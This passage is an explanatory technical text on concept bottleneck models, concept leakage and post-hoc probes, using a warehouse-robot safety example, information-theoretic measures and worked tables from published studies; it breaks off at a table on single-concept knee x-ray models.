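# Concept bottleneck models and concept leakage, compared with post-hoc probes

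## World models, concepts and probes

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts properties with human names, such as "the door is open", and then computes its output from those predictions alone. Researchers build such models so that people can read, check and correct the steps between input and output. A known weakness is concept leakage, in which the predictions carry information beyond the properties they are named for. The main alternative is the post-hoc probe, a small predictor that a researcher fits to the internal values of an already trained network to read a property from them.

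Concept bottleneck models and post-hoc probes both aim to link the variables inside a network to concepts that people use. People state safety requirements in human terms, such as "no one is in the lane", while a network computes with thousands of unnamed numbers. A concept is a property with a human name and a value that a human can check. A concept link is the claimed correspondence between a variable inside a model and a concept in the world. Without a concept link, nobody can infer facts about the world from facts about the network.

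### World models and latent variables

A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its state and an action. A robot with a world model can try out plans before it moves: it feeds candidate actions to the model, compares the predicted results and carries out the best plan. Some world models generate the future as video. Latent world models predict a compressed internal description of the scene instead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe them as a pair of functions, which one can write as

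$$z_t = E(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = D(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder $E$ turns the observations so far ($x$, for instance camera images) and the past actions ($a$) into a list of numbers $z$, whose entries are the latent variables. The dynamics model $D$ predicts the next list from $z$ and the next action. Training typically pushes each predicted list towards the list that the encoder computes from the next real observation, and nobody has to specify what an entry stands for.

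Accurate predictions do not show what each entry of $z$ means. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) point out in *AI in a vat* that an agent that sees only its own actions and their outcomes cannot tell apart a whole class of world models with different internal states. For example, if the entries of $z$ are mixed together by any reversible formula and the mixing is undone at the start of every later computation, all the predictions stay the same, but every entry has changed its meaning. A familiar quantity can also be spread over several entries. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that large video encoders spread the direction of an object's motion over tens of dimensions, and that changing it took a coordinated edit to dozens of them.

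### Guaranteed safe AI

Unnamed variables become a safety problem when someone tries to use them in a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous AI system, because testers can miss a serious failure. It proposes that such a system should have a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components together. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, ideally a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

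The certificate holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade world models by how much safety each sort would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
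- Level 3: causal models, possibly machine-written, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A latent world model fresh from training belongs at Level 1, and simulators at that level can be a long way from the truth. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave 11 video world models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as a box resting just before or just past the point where it falls off a table. A model passed a pair only if it got both futures right, which random guessing would manage 25% of the time. The best model averaged 18.3%. (Falling below chance is easy here: a model that predicts the same future for both pictures scores zero.)

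Small errors in the world model also matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

They also grade specifications from 0 to 7, and concepts enter at Level 4. A Level 4 specification is a logical formula at the top, but some of its basic terms are uninterpreted neural networks that link a human concept to physical states. People can therefore inspect the formula's logic but not the meaning of a term such as "person".

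### The warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot has one rule, which is never to move while a person is in the aisle. Its latent world model describes each moment with 64 numbers, and its engineers believe the seventeenth is above 0.5 when somebody is in the aisle. They write the rule as "if $z_{17} > 0.5$, then the wheel speed is zero". A verifier then proves that the controller satisfies this formula in every latent state the model can reach.

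That theorem is about arithmetic, so to apply it to people, the engineers have to add the premise that $z_{17} > 0.5$ whenever a person is in the aisle. Nothing in the proof supports this premise. Suppose all the workers in the training footage wore yellow vests, and $z_{17}$ tracks yellow vests. When a visitor in a grey coat steps into the aisle, $z_{17}$ stays at 0.1 and the robot hits the visitor, even though the theorem is still true.

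For safety, $z_{17}$ must go up for every person, because a person it misses may get hurt. It can go up for other things too. If it goes up for a yellow crate, the robot stops unnecessarily and the warehouse loses some time.

Such a guarantee can also fail when the concept link is intact. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot whose world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, although forklift traffic absent from its training data makes the shortcut unsafe. The robot's forecast is wrong, whereas in the grey coat case the model can forecast $z_{17}$ perfectly but people have given $z_{17}$ the wrong name.

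### How a probe works

For a model that already exists, the usual way to supply a concept link is to fit a probe. The engineers freeze the model so that nothing in it changes, run it on, say, 20,000 recorded frames, and store the latent list $z$ for each one. People label every frame with $c = 1$ if a person is in the aisle and $c = 0$ if not. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

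where $w$ is a list of weights, one per latent variable, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means searching for the $w$ and $b$ that bring $p$ close to the labels; the standard penalty is $-\log p$ on frames with a person and $-\log(1-p)$ on frames without. For a measured quantity such as distance, researchers drop $\sigma$ and fit a linear formula. They score it by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reading, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

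The test uses only frames left out of the fitting. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fit small nonlinear probes on 80% of complete episodes, test them on the rest, and compare the error with that of a control with shuffled targets. Keeping episodes whole matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split by frame would put near copies in both the fitting and test sets. Raw accuracy can also mislead. If a person is in the aisle in 2% of frames, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 98% of the time, so the probe should be judged by the share of people it misses.

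### What a probe score supports

If the probe detects 99.9% of the people in the test frames, that score directly supports only the claim that the latent variables contain the concept in a readable form, usually called decodability. Whether the model uses the concept and whether the readout will stay accurate on new data are separate questions.

Even a claim that a concept can be decoded needs a control, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model of that time. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random tag instead, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control; a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%.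 The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity (26.0 points for the linear probe, 4.5 for the network). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that such a control task is a poor imitation of language, because a pure memoriser would solve it best. Selectivity is nonetheless still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for a probe's score.

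When probing a world model, a useful control is to run the same probe on the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models of the Atari game Breakout. In one of them, IRIS, a linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The same probe failed completely on raw pixels, so the model's processing had made the position linearly readable. The paddle's position could be predicted with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from both the model and the raw pixels, so that score is not evidence that the model learned anything.

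How well a probe can read a quantity from a model does not establish how well the model uses it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They fitted linear probes for these hidden quantities and separately measured how strongly the model's forecasts depended on them, on a scale where 1 matches the real physics and 0 means no dependence. Then they trained a version with extra targets that made the quantities easier to read. The probe's $R^2$ for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the dependence of the predicted push on mass rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error of that prediction did not fall. On freely gliding objects, a probe could read drag from this version almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag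 would glide further, when they actually glide less far. Another model had a weaker drag readout, but its predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate (1.04). These are small models in a two-dimensional world, but they are sufficient as counterexamples.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of a latent world model on a block-pushing planning task. The variants' probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, but their success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

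There is, however, some evidence that IRIS uses the variables. Zhang shifted the model's internal states along the directions that the probes had found, and larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of 0.96 and above. Zhang takes this as confirmation, but the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit should have put it. A large enough shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions.

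The warehouse depends most on the claim about new data, which a held-out test supports least. Even on familiar data, a probe that misses nobody in 3,000 independent test frames with a person could still, at 95% confidence, have a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000. That figure also assumes that the robot's working conditions resemble the test frames. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data shifted, and the raw score could not show whether the model's representation had got worse or the new data held less information about the target. In language models, the problem can lie in the probe itself. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes did badly when carried over from one kind of data to another but still did well when fitted afresh to each kind, so the information was still there but its relation to the label had changed.

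A verifier also needs the readout to be accurate both on states the model has encoded from a camera and on states it has predicted. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary starting conditions under which world models fail. In one case, the error in a forecast position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels while the probe's reading error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66, so an engineer checking only the probe's accuracy would have missed the failure.

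### Entropy and mutual information

Decodability is a claim about information, and information theory puts numbers on it. Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is about a value before seeing it. In bits, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$ and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known.

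If two people each toss a fair coin, you learn nothing about one result from seeing the other, so the mutual information between the results is 0 bits. If one person tosses the first coin and lays the second down to match it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If that person fails to match the coins one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits.

The conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X|C)$, measures how much information $X$ adds about $Y$ once $C$ is known. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, $C$ could be the first result, $X$ both results, and $Y$ the number of heads. Someone who has seen the first coin then still gains 1 bit about $Y$ by looking at both.

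In the warehouse, a person is in the aisle in 2% of frames, so the concept "person in the aisle" has an entropy of only about 0.14 bits. A single latent variable stored as a 16-bit number can hold up to 16 bits. Even a variable that predicts the concept perfectly therefore has room for much more information, such as the time of day, the colour of the vest or the forklift behind the shelf. A probe for people does not show what else, if anything, the variable holds.

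A post-hoc probe is fitted to a model's latent variables after training. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and label the concepts beforehand, and the model must compute its output from those concepts alone. Tan and colleagues' experiment gives reason for some caution, because training for readable quantities did not make the forecasts use them properly. However, those forecasts could also draw on the rest of the latent state, which a bottleneck is meant to prevent. Does a concept link built into the model this way hold up better than one fitted afterwards?

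## How a concept bottleneck is built and trained

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions, one feeding the other. The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each named concept, and the label predictor $f$ turns those numbers into the output:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

The hats mark predictions, so $c$ is the true value of the concepts and $\hat c$ is the model's estimate. For the warehouse robot, $x$ could be a camera frame, and the concepts could be "person in the aisle", "forklift moving" and "door open". The output could be a decision to drive or stop, which the label predictor makes from the concepts without receiving the frame.

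Computer vision researchers built recognisers for faces and animals on this plan in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple change to an ordinary network. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and training penalises each unit for differing from the labels for its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training data, but the finished model needs only $x$.

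### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training example is a triple $(x, c, y)$ of an input, its true concept values and the correct output. A loss $L_Y$ measures how far a predicted output is from the correct one, and a loss $L_{C_j}$ does the same for the $j$-th concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit the two halves of the model.

Independent training fits them apart, each on true values:

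$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $i$ runs over the training examples, and "arg min" means the function that makes the sum smallest. The label predictor learns only from correct concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's predictions, including kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training.

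Sequential training fits the same encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's outputs:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

If the encoder usually gives "person" a value of only 0.3 in dim light, the label predictor can now learn to stop the robot at 0.3.

Joint training fits both halves at once on a summed loss:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

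Errors in the final output now change the encoder as well, so training can shift the concept values in whatever way helps the task. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much any resulting increase in concept loss adds to the total loss. Suppose a change to the encoder would cut the task loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 1. The total would rise by 0.95 if $\lambda = 1$, so training avoids the change, but it would fall by 0.04 if $\lambda = 0.01$, so training makes it. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches that of sequential training.

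### Logits, probabilities, hard values and vectors

For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder's raw output is a logit, which can be any real number and is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no". The function $\sigma$ turns the logit into a probability, and a threshold at 0.5 turns the probability into a hard value of 0 or 1. If the three warehouse logits are 2.2, −3.0 and 0.4, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.60, and the hard values are 1, 0 and 1. An engineer can pass the logits, the probabilities or the hard values to the label predictor.

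The choice affects accuracy and ease of use. When Koh and colleagues switched a jointly trained bird classifier from logits to probabilities, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because $\sigma$ flattens large values and makes training harder. But logits are awkward to correct by hand, since a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values instead. Hard values make the label predictor easy to inspect, since with three concepts it is a table of eight rows. But a threshold has zero gradient almost everywhere, so joint training needs a workaround to send the task error back through it.

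A richer option is to give each concept a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the input for every concept, $\hat c_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^-$ for "absent". A scoring function reads both and gives a probability $\hat p_i$, and the label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-.$$

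All parts of this model are trained jointly. During training, each concept's prediction $\hat p_i$ is replaced with the true label a quarter of the time, so that the model also learns to respond to human corrections.

Vectors help most when the named concepts are too few for the task. In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sorted photographs of faces into 256 classes using six yes-or-no concepts, which have only 64 possible combinations. Hard values could not separate all the classes, yet the vector model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. The vectors carry the additional information. For instance, $\hat c_i^+$ might be $(3, 1)$ in one picture and $(3, -2)$ in another. With $\hat c_i^- = (-1, 0)$ and $\hat p_i = 0.9$ in both, the label predictor receives $(2.6, 0.9)$ for the first picture and $(2.6, -1.8)$ for the second. In their bird model, the vectors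 for "has white wings" formed clusters by species. They regard this capacity as an advantage, and it does raise accuracy, but the same concept probability can now accompany many different inputs to the label predictor.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general definition that covers all these versions. The encoder produces an output $\hat c$ with $m$ numbers per concept, and a separate scoring function $s$ turns these into the probabilities $\hat p = s(\hat c)$ that people read. The label predictor uses $\hat c$, so its inputs differ from the values people read unless the model passes it the probabilities themselves.

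### Knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three training schemes on two tasks. One was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

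One comparison model was a standard network trained without concept labels, with linear probes fitted to it afterwards. Another was trained with an auxiliary concept loss, so it predicts the concepts alongside the output but does not compute the output from them. X-ray errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), and bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | X-ray task error | Bird task error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
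|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Auxiliary concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance. The sequential model matched the standard network while training on only about a quarter of the data. This task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

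On the bird task, independent and sequential training added more than six percentage points of error, and joint training removed most of that increase. A concept error of 3.4% over 112 concepts is about four wrong attributes per photograph, which may be enough to confuse similar species. The joint model's concept error was slightly lower than the other two bottlenecks', so the concept scores do not show how its encoder had changed to help the task.

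### The comparison with probes

The probes predicted concepts clearly worse than the bottlenecks did. On x-rays, their average RMSE was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottlenecks. The concept grades were standardised, so always guessing the average would score about 1. On birds, the concept error was 0.09 for the probes and 0.03 for the bottlenecks. The F1 score is a fairer measure here because most attributes are absent from most birds. It combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottlenecks.

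These figures do not show that the bottleneck caused the difference, because concept labels shaped the whole encoder of a CBM but only the final readout of a probed network. The natural control is the network with the auxiliary loss, whose layers also learned from concept labels, but Koh and colleagues do not report its concept error. They also probed only one layer for the birds. Both base networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, are about ten years old, and probes might do better on the features of a modern network.

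The labels are another limitation. A single crowdworker without expert training labelled each photograph, and the answers were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label, whatever its own picture showed. A much simpler readout is therefore to look up the attributes of the species that the standard network predicts. The network predicts the right species 82.5% of the time, and every attribute is then right too. Even if 30% of the attributes were wrong whenever the species was wrong, the average concept error would be about 5%, well below the probe's 9.3%. So part of the probe's deficit on birds probably comes from its being linear.

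The x-ray labels describe individual knees, but they have a similar flaw. Radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in participants with osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else.

Koh and colleagues had a further objection to probes, which is that finding a concept in a network's activations does not tell anyone how to change that concept alone. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, later proposed a method. Given activations $z$, a probe $q$ and the concept values $c'$ that a user wants, they search for

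$$\arg\min_{z'}\; \mu\, L_C\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z'),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\mu$ a weight. The result is a set of activations close to the old ones from which the probe reads the desired values, and the rest of the network then runs on $z'$. On chest x-rays, networks that they had fine-tuned for such edits responded to corrections better than CBMs did. The method does rely on the probe, though. If a probe for "person" really reads yellow vests, the edit will push the activations towards a yellow vest.

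### Birds on new backgrounds

A bottleneck can also change which accidental patterns a model learns. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in the training pictures, so that all robins might appear against the sky, then shuffled the pairings in the test pictures. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one.

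Their explanation is that many species share each concept. Birds with black wings, for example, appeared against many backgrounds, so the background predicted black wings poorly even though it predicted the species very well. The bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half of the birds, and their concept error, at about 7%, was twice that on the ordinary photographs.

By the same reasoning, a bottleneck will not help when another feature perfectly predicts the concept in the training data. Every person in the warehouse footage wore a yellow vest, so an encoder trained on those labels can learn "yellow vest" just as easily as a probe can.

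### What the architecture guarantees

If two inputs give the same values in the concept layer, the model must give them the same output. Once those values are known, the input adds no information about the model's output, so the conditional mutual information $I(\hat Y; X \mid \hat C)$ is zero. This follows from the architecture alone, so it holds however the model is trained and for inputs unlike any in the training data.

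But the guarantee covers only $\hat c$, the numbers in the layer, not $c$, the facts they are named after. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss trains each variable to contain its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, one variable could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

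Suppose the warehouse encoder gives "person" a logit of 5 for someone in a yellow vest, 6 for someone in a grey coat, and −5 for an empty aisle. The concept readout is correct in all three cases. But a label predictor could still stop the robot at 5 and let it drive at 6. The robot would then hit the person in the grey coat, even though the label predictor's output depended only on the "person" logit.

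Hard values would rule out this particular case, since both people would become a 1. But even a layer of hard values can hold more information than the task needs. Naming one of 200 species takes at most about 7.6 bits, while 112 yes-or-no values can hold up to 112 bits.

### Auxiliary losses, side channels and post-hoc bottlenecks

Researchers use concept labels in several other designs, and some of these share the name "bottleneck" without the guarantee.

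With an auxiliary concept loss, the network predicts the concepts and the output separately from the same internal features. This design had the lowest bird error in the table above, but overwriting a predicted concept does not change the output, because the output is not computed from the concepts. The concept predictor is closer to a probe than to a bottleneck, though its labels also helped train the network.

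A model with a side channel computes its output from both the concepts and another representation of the input. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as $\hat y = f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ can be any such representation. Engineers add a side channel when the named concepts leave out information the task needs. The output can then change while every named concept stays the same. The side channel may also carry a second copy of a named concept. If someone corrects "person" from 0 to 1, the label predictor may still receive a signal for "nobody there" through $\psi(x)$.

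A post-hoc CBM puts a concept layer on a network that somebody else has already trained. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze the network and collect, in most of their experiments, 50 pairs of pictures with and without each concept. A linear classifier separates the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector $v_i$. For a new picture with activations $a$, the value of concept $i$ is the projection

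$$\hat c_i = \frac{a \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear predictor, one that gives most concepts a weight of zero or near it, computes the output from these values. In effect this is a set of linear probes with a label predictor on top. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists fitting linear probes, and taking their weights as the concept vectors, among the ways to build such a layer.

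How much accuracy the post-hoc model loses depends on the concepts. With eight concepts for skin lesions, it separated malignant from benign almost as well as the original network, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.963. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.) On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general visual concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 68.0% by adding a second predictor that takes the activations directly as input, but this is a side channel, so the gain comes from outside the concept layer.

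Even without a side channel, the concepts may restrict a post-hoc CBM very little. A linear projection followed by a linear predictor is a single linear function of the activations. If there are as many linearly independent concept vectors as activation dimensions, that function can be any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass the concept bottleneck entirely.

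### The field in 2026

Research on CBMs has grown quickly and has not settled on one design. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) classified more than 100 works, including 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Joint and sequential training are both common, and neither dominates. Most models pass continuous values to a linear label predictor. More than 80% of the papers cover only images, though a few cover text, video, time series and reinforcement learning.

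The biggest change since 2020 is where the concepts come from. Many recent models take their list of concepts from a language model and detect them with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, so nobody has to label the concepts in the training pictures by hand. However, how well a variable matches its name then depends on how well CLIP detects the named concept, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised medical concepts than for everyday ones such as "red".

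Evaluation methods have changed less. Knab and colleagues found no standard way to test whether a concept variable follows the intended feature of the input or carries other information. The bird photographs are still a common benchmark, despite their biased annotations.

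## What concept leakage is and how it arises

Concept leakage is information about the task or other concepts that a predicted concept carries but the true concept does not. The warehouse encoder leaked when it gave "person" a higher logit for someone in a grey coat than for someone in a yellow vest, because the true concept is "yes" for both people and contains nothing about their clothes.

The comparison with the true concept matters because even a faithful concept carries information about other things. If forklifts move only when the aisle is empty, you can infer from a person's presence in the aisle that no forklift is moving. A faithful "person" score also carries that information, so only information beyond what the true concept carries counts as leakage.

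### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper on leakage writes its two forms as comparisons of mutual information. Task leakage means that the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ holds more information about the correct output $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it holds more information about some other concept $C_j$:

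$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of the first form, in which a model predicting whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". An example of the second would be a "person" score that also reveals whether the warehouse door is open. Each excess can be turned into a leakage score, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found both scores above zero for an ordinary CBM.

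*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage for the whole layer at once, as $I(Y;\hat C \mid C)$, the information the predicted concepts add about the output when all the true concepts are already known. This measure can miss inter-concept leakage. For example, if "door open" is one of the named concepts, a "person" score that reveals whether the door is open adds nothing once the door's true state is known, so the measure does not count it. If the concept set is complete, the input adds nothing about the output once the true concepts are known. The predicted concepts are computed from the input, so the measure is then always zero, even if inter-concept leakage occurs.

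### The two-coin example

Suppose the concept $c$ and the label $y$ are independent fair coins, and the input shows both. The only named concept is $c$, which is useless for predicting $y$. An honest encoder would give a score of 0 or 1 to match $c$. A leaky one could give these scores instead:

| Concept $c$ | Label $y$ | Score | Thresholded score | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 |
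| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 |

The thresholded score matches the concept in every row, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a score of 0.1 or 0.6 means that $y$ is 0, and a score of 0.4 or 0.9 means that it is 1. The true concept has 0 bits of information about the label and the predicted concept has 1 bit, which is all there is to know. (The label predictor must be able to change its answer three times along the scale. A linear one cannot do that, but a small neural network can.)

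Whether joint training prefers the leaky encoder depends on what the leak costs and what it gains. The concept loss in the table is the same logarithmic penalty that is standard for probes. It averages 0.308 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms, whereas the honest encoder's concept loss is zero. With honest scores, the label predictor can do no better than give each value of $y$ a probability of one half, for a task loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. With leaky scores its task loss can fall to zero. The totals are therefore

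$$\text{honest: } 0.693 + \lambda \cdot 0, \qquad \text{leaky: } 0 + \lambda \cdot 0.308,$$

and the leak pays whenever $\lambda$ is below $0.693/0.308$, or about 2.25. For comparison, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for their birds.

### What raising λ can and cannot do

At $\lambda = 3$, the scores in the table no longer give a lower total loss than an encoder that doesn't leak, but scores closer to 0 and 1 do. With 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, the average concept loss is only 0.015 nats, and leaking lowers the total loss for $\lambda$ up to about 46. As the scores move even closer to 0 and 1, the concept loss shrinks towards zero while $y$ remains readable in principle. So in this example, no finite $\lambda$ makes the encoder that doesn't leak the best one.

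A higher $\lambda$ can push the scores for different labels closer together, which makes the leak harder to use. Noise that moves each score by 0.01 can obscure the difference between 0.01 and 0.02, but not the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. The label predictor also has to learn a much steeper function to separate scores that are closer together.

This protection mostly disappears if the label predictor receives logits, because the concept loss is nearly the same for all confident, correct logits. An encoder could use the logits −20, −10, 10 and 20 for the four rows. These are at least ten apart and so easy to distinguish, but their average concept loss is only about 0.00002 nats, so the leak lowers the total loss for $\lambda$ up to roughly 30,000. Results from trained models fit this. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated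 it, that it worked less well for logits, and that setting it too high hurt task performance.

Leaking often raises the concept loss by less than it does in the coin example, where an encoder that doesn't leak always outputs a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose the pictures are blurry and the true probability of the concept is 0.7 in every one. An encoder that outputs 0.69 when $y$ is 0 and 0.71 when $y$ is 1 raises its expected concept loss by only about 0.00024 nats, because the loss curve is flat at its lowest point. This leak therefore lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to nearly 3,000.

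### When the label predictor is too simple

The coins leak because the concept carries no information about the label. But joint training can reward leakage even when the concepts determine the label, if the label predictor cannot represent the rule that connects the two. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists this among the causes of leakage.

Suppose the output should be "yes" when exactly one of two doors is open. The two concepts settle the answer, but no linear formula with a threshold can compute it from zeros and ones. The encoder can get around this:

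| Door A | Door B | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |
| closed | open | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | yes |
| open | closed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | yes |
| open | open | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear rule "sum above 1.25" now gives the right output. However, the task loss has made the score for door A also encode whether door B is open, which is called inter-concept leakage. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 both mean that A is closed, but only 0.4 means that B is open.

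If leaks between concepts often arise in this way, reducing task leakage should reduce them too. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports such a result. Early in training, the model's concept activations grouped by predicted class. Adding a penalty on task leakage cut measured task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. Inter-concept leakage also fell substantially, although the penalty had no term for it.

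### X-rays with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the clearest demonstration of leakage in a realistic joint model in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* On the knee x-ray task, they trained bottleneck models with a single concept in the layer, once for each of the ten concepts, keeping Koh and colleagues' $\lambda$ of 1. They compared these models with an "oracle" trained to predict the arthritis grade from the true value of that one concept. A model whose bottleneck carried only its concept should do about as well as the oracle at best.

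| Model | Task error with one concept (RMSE) | Task error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
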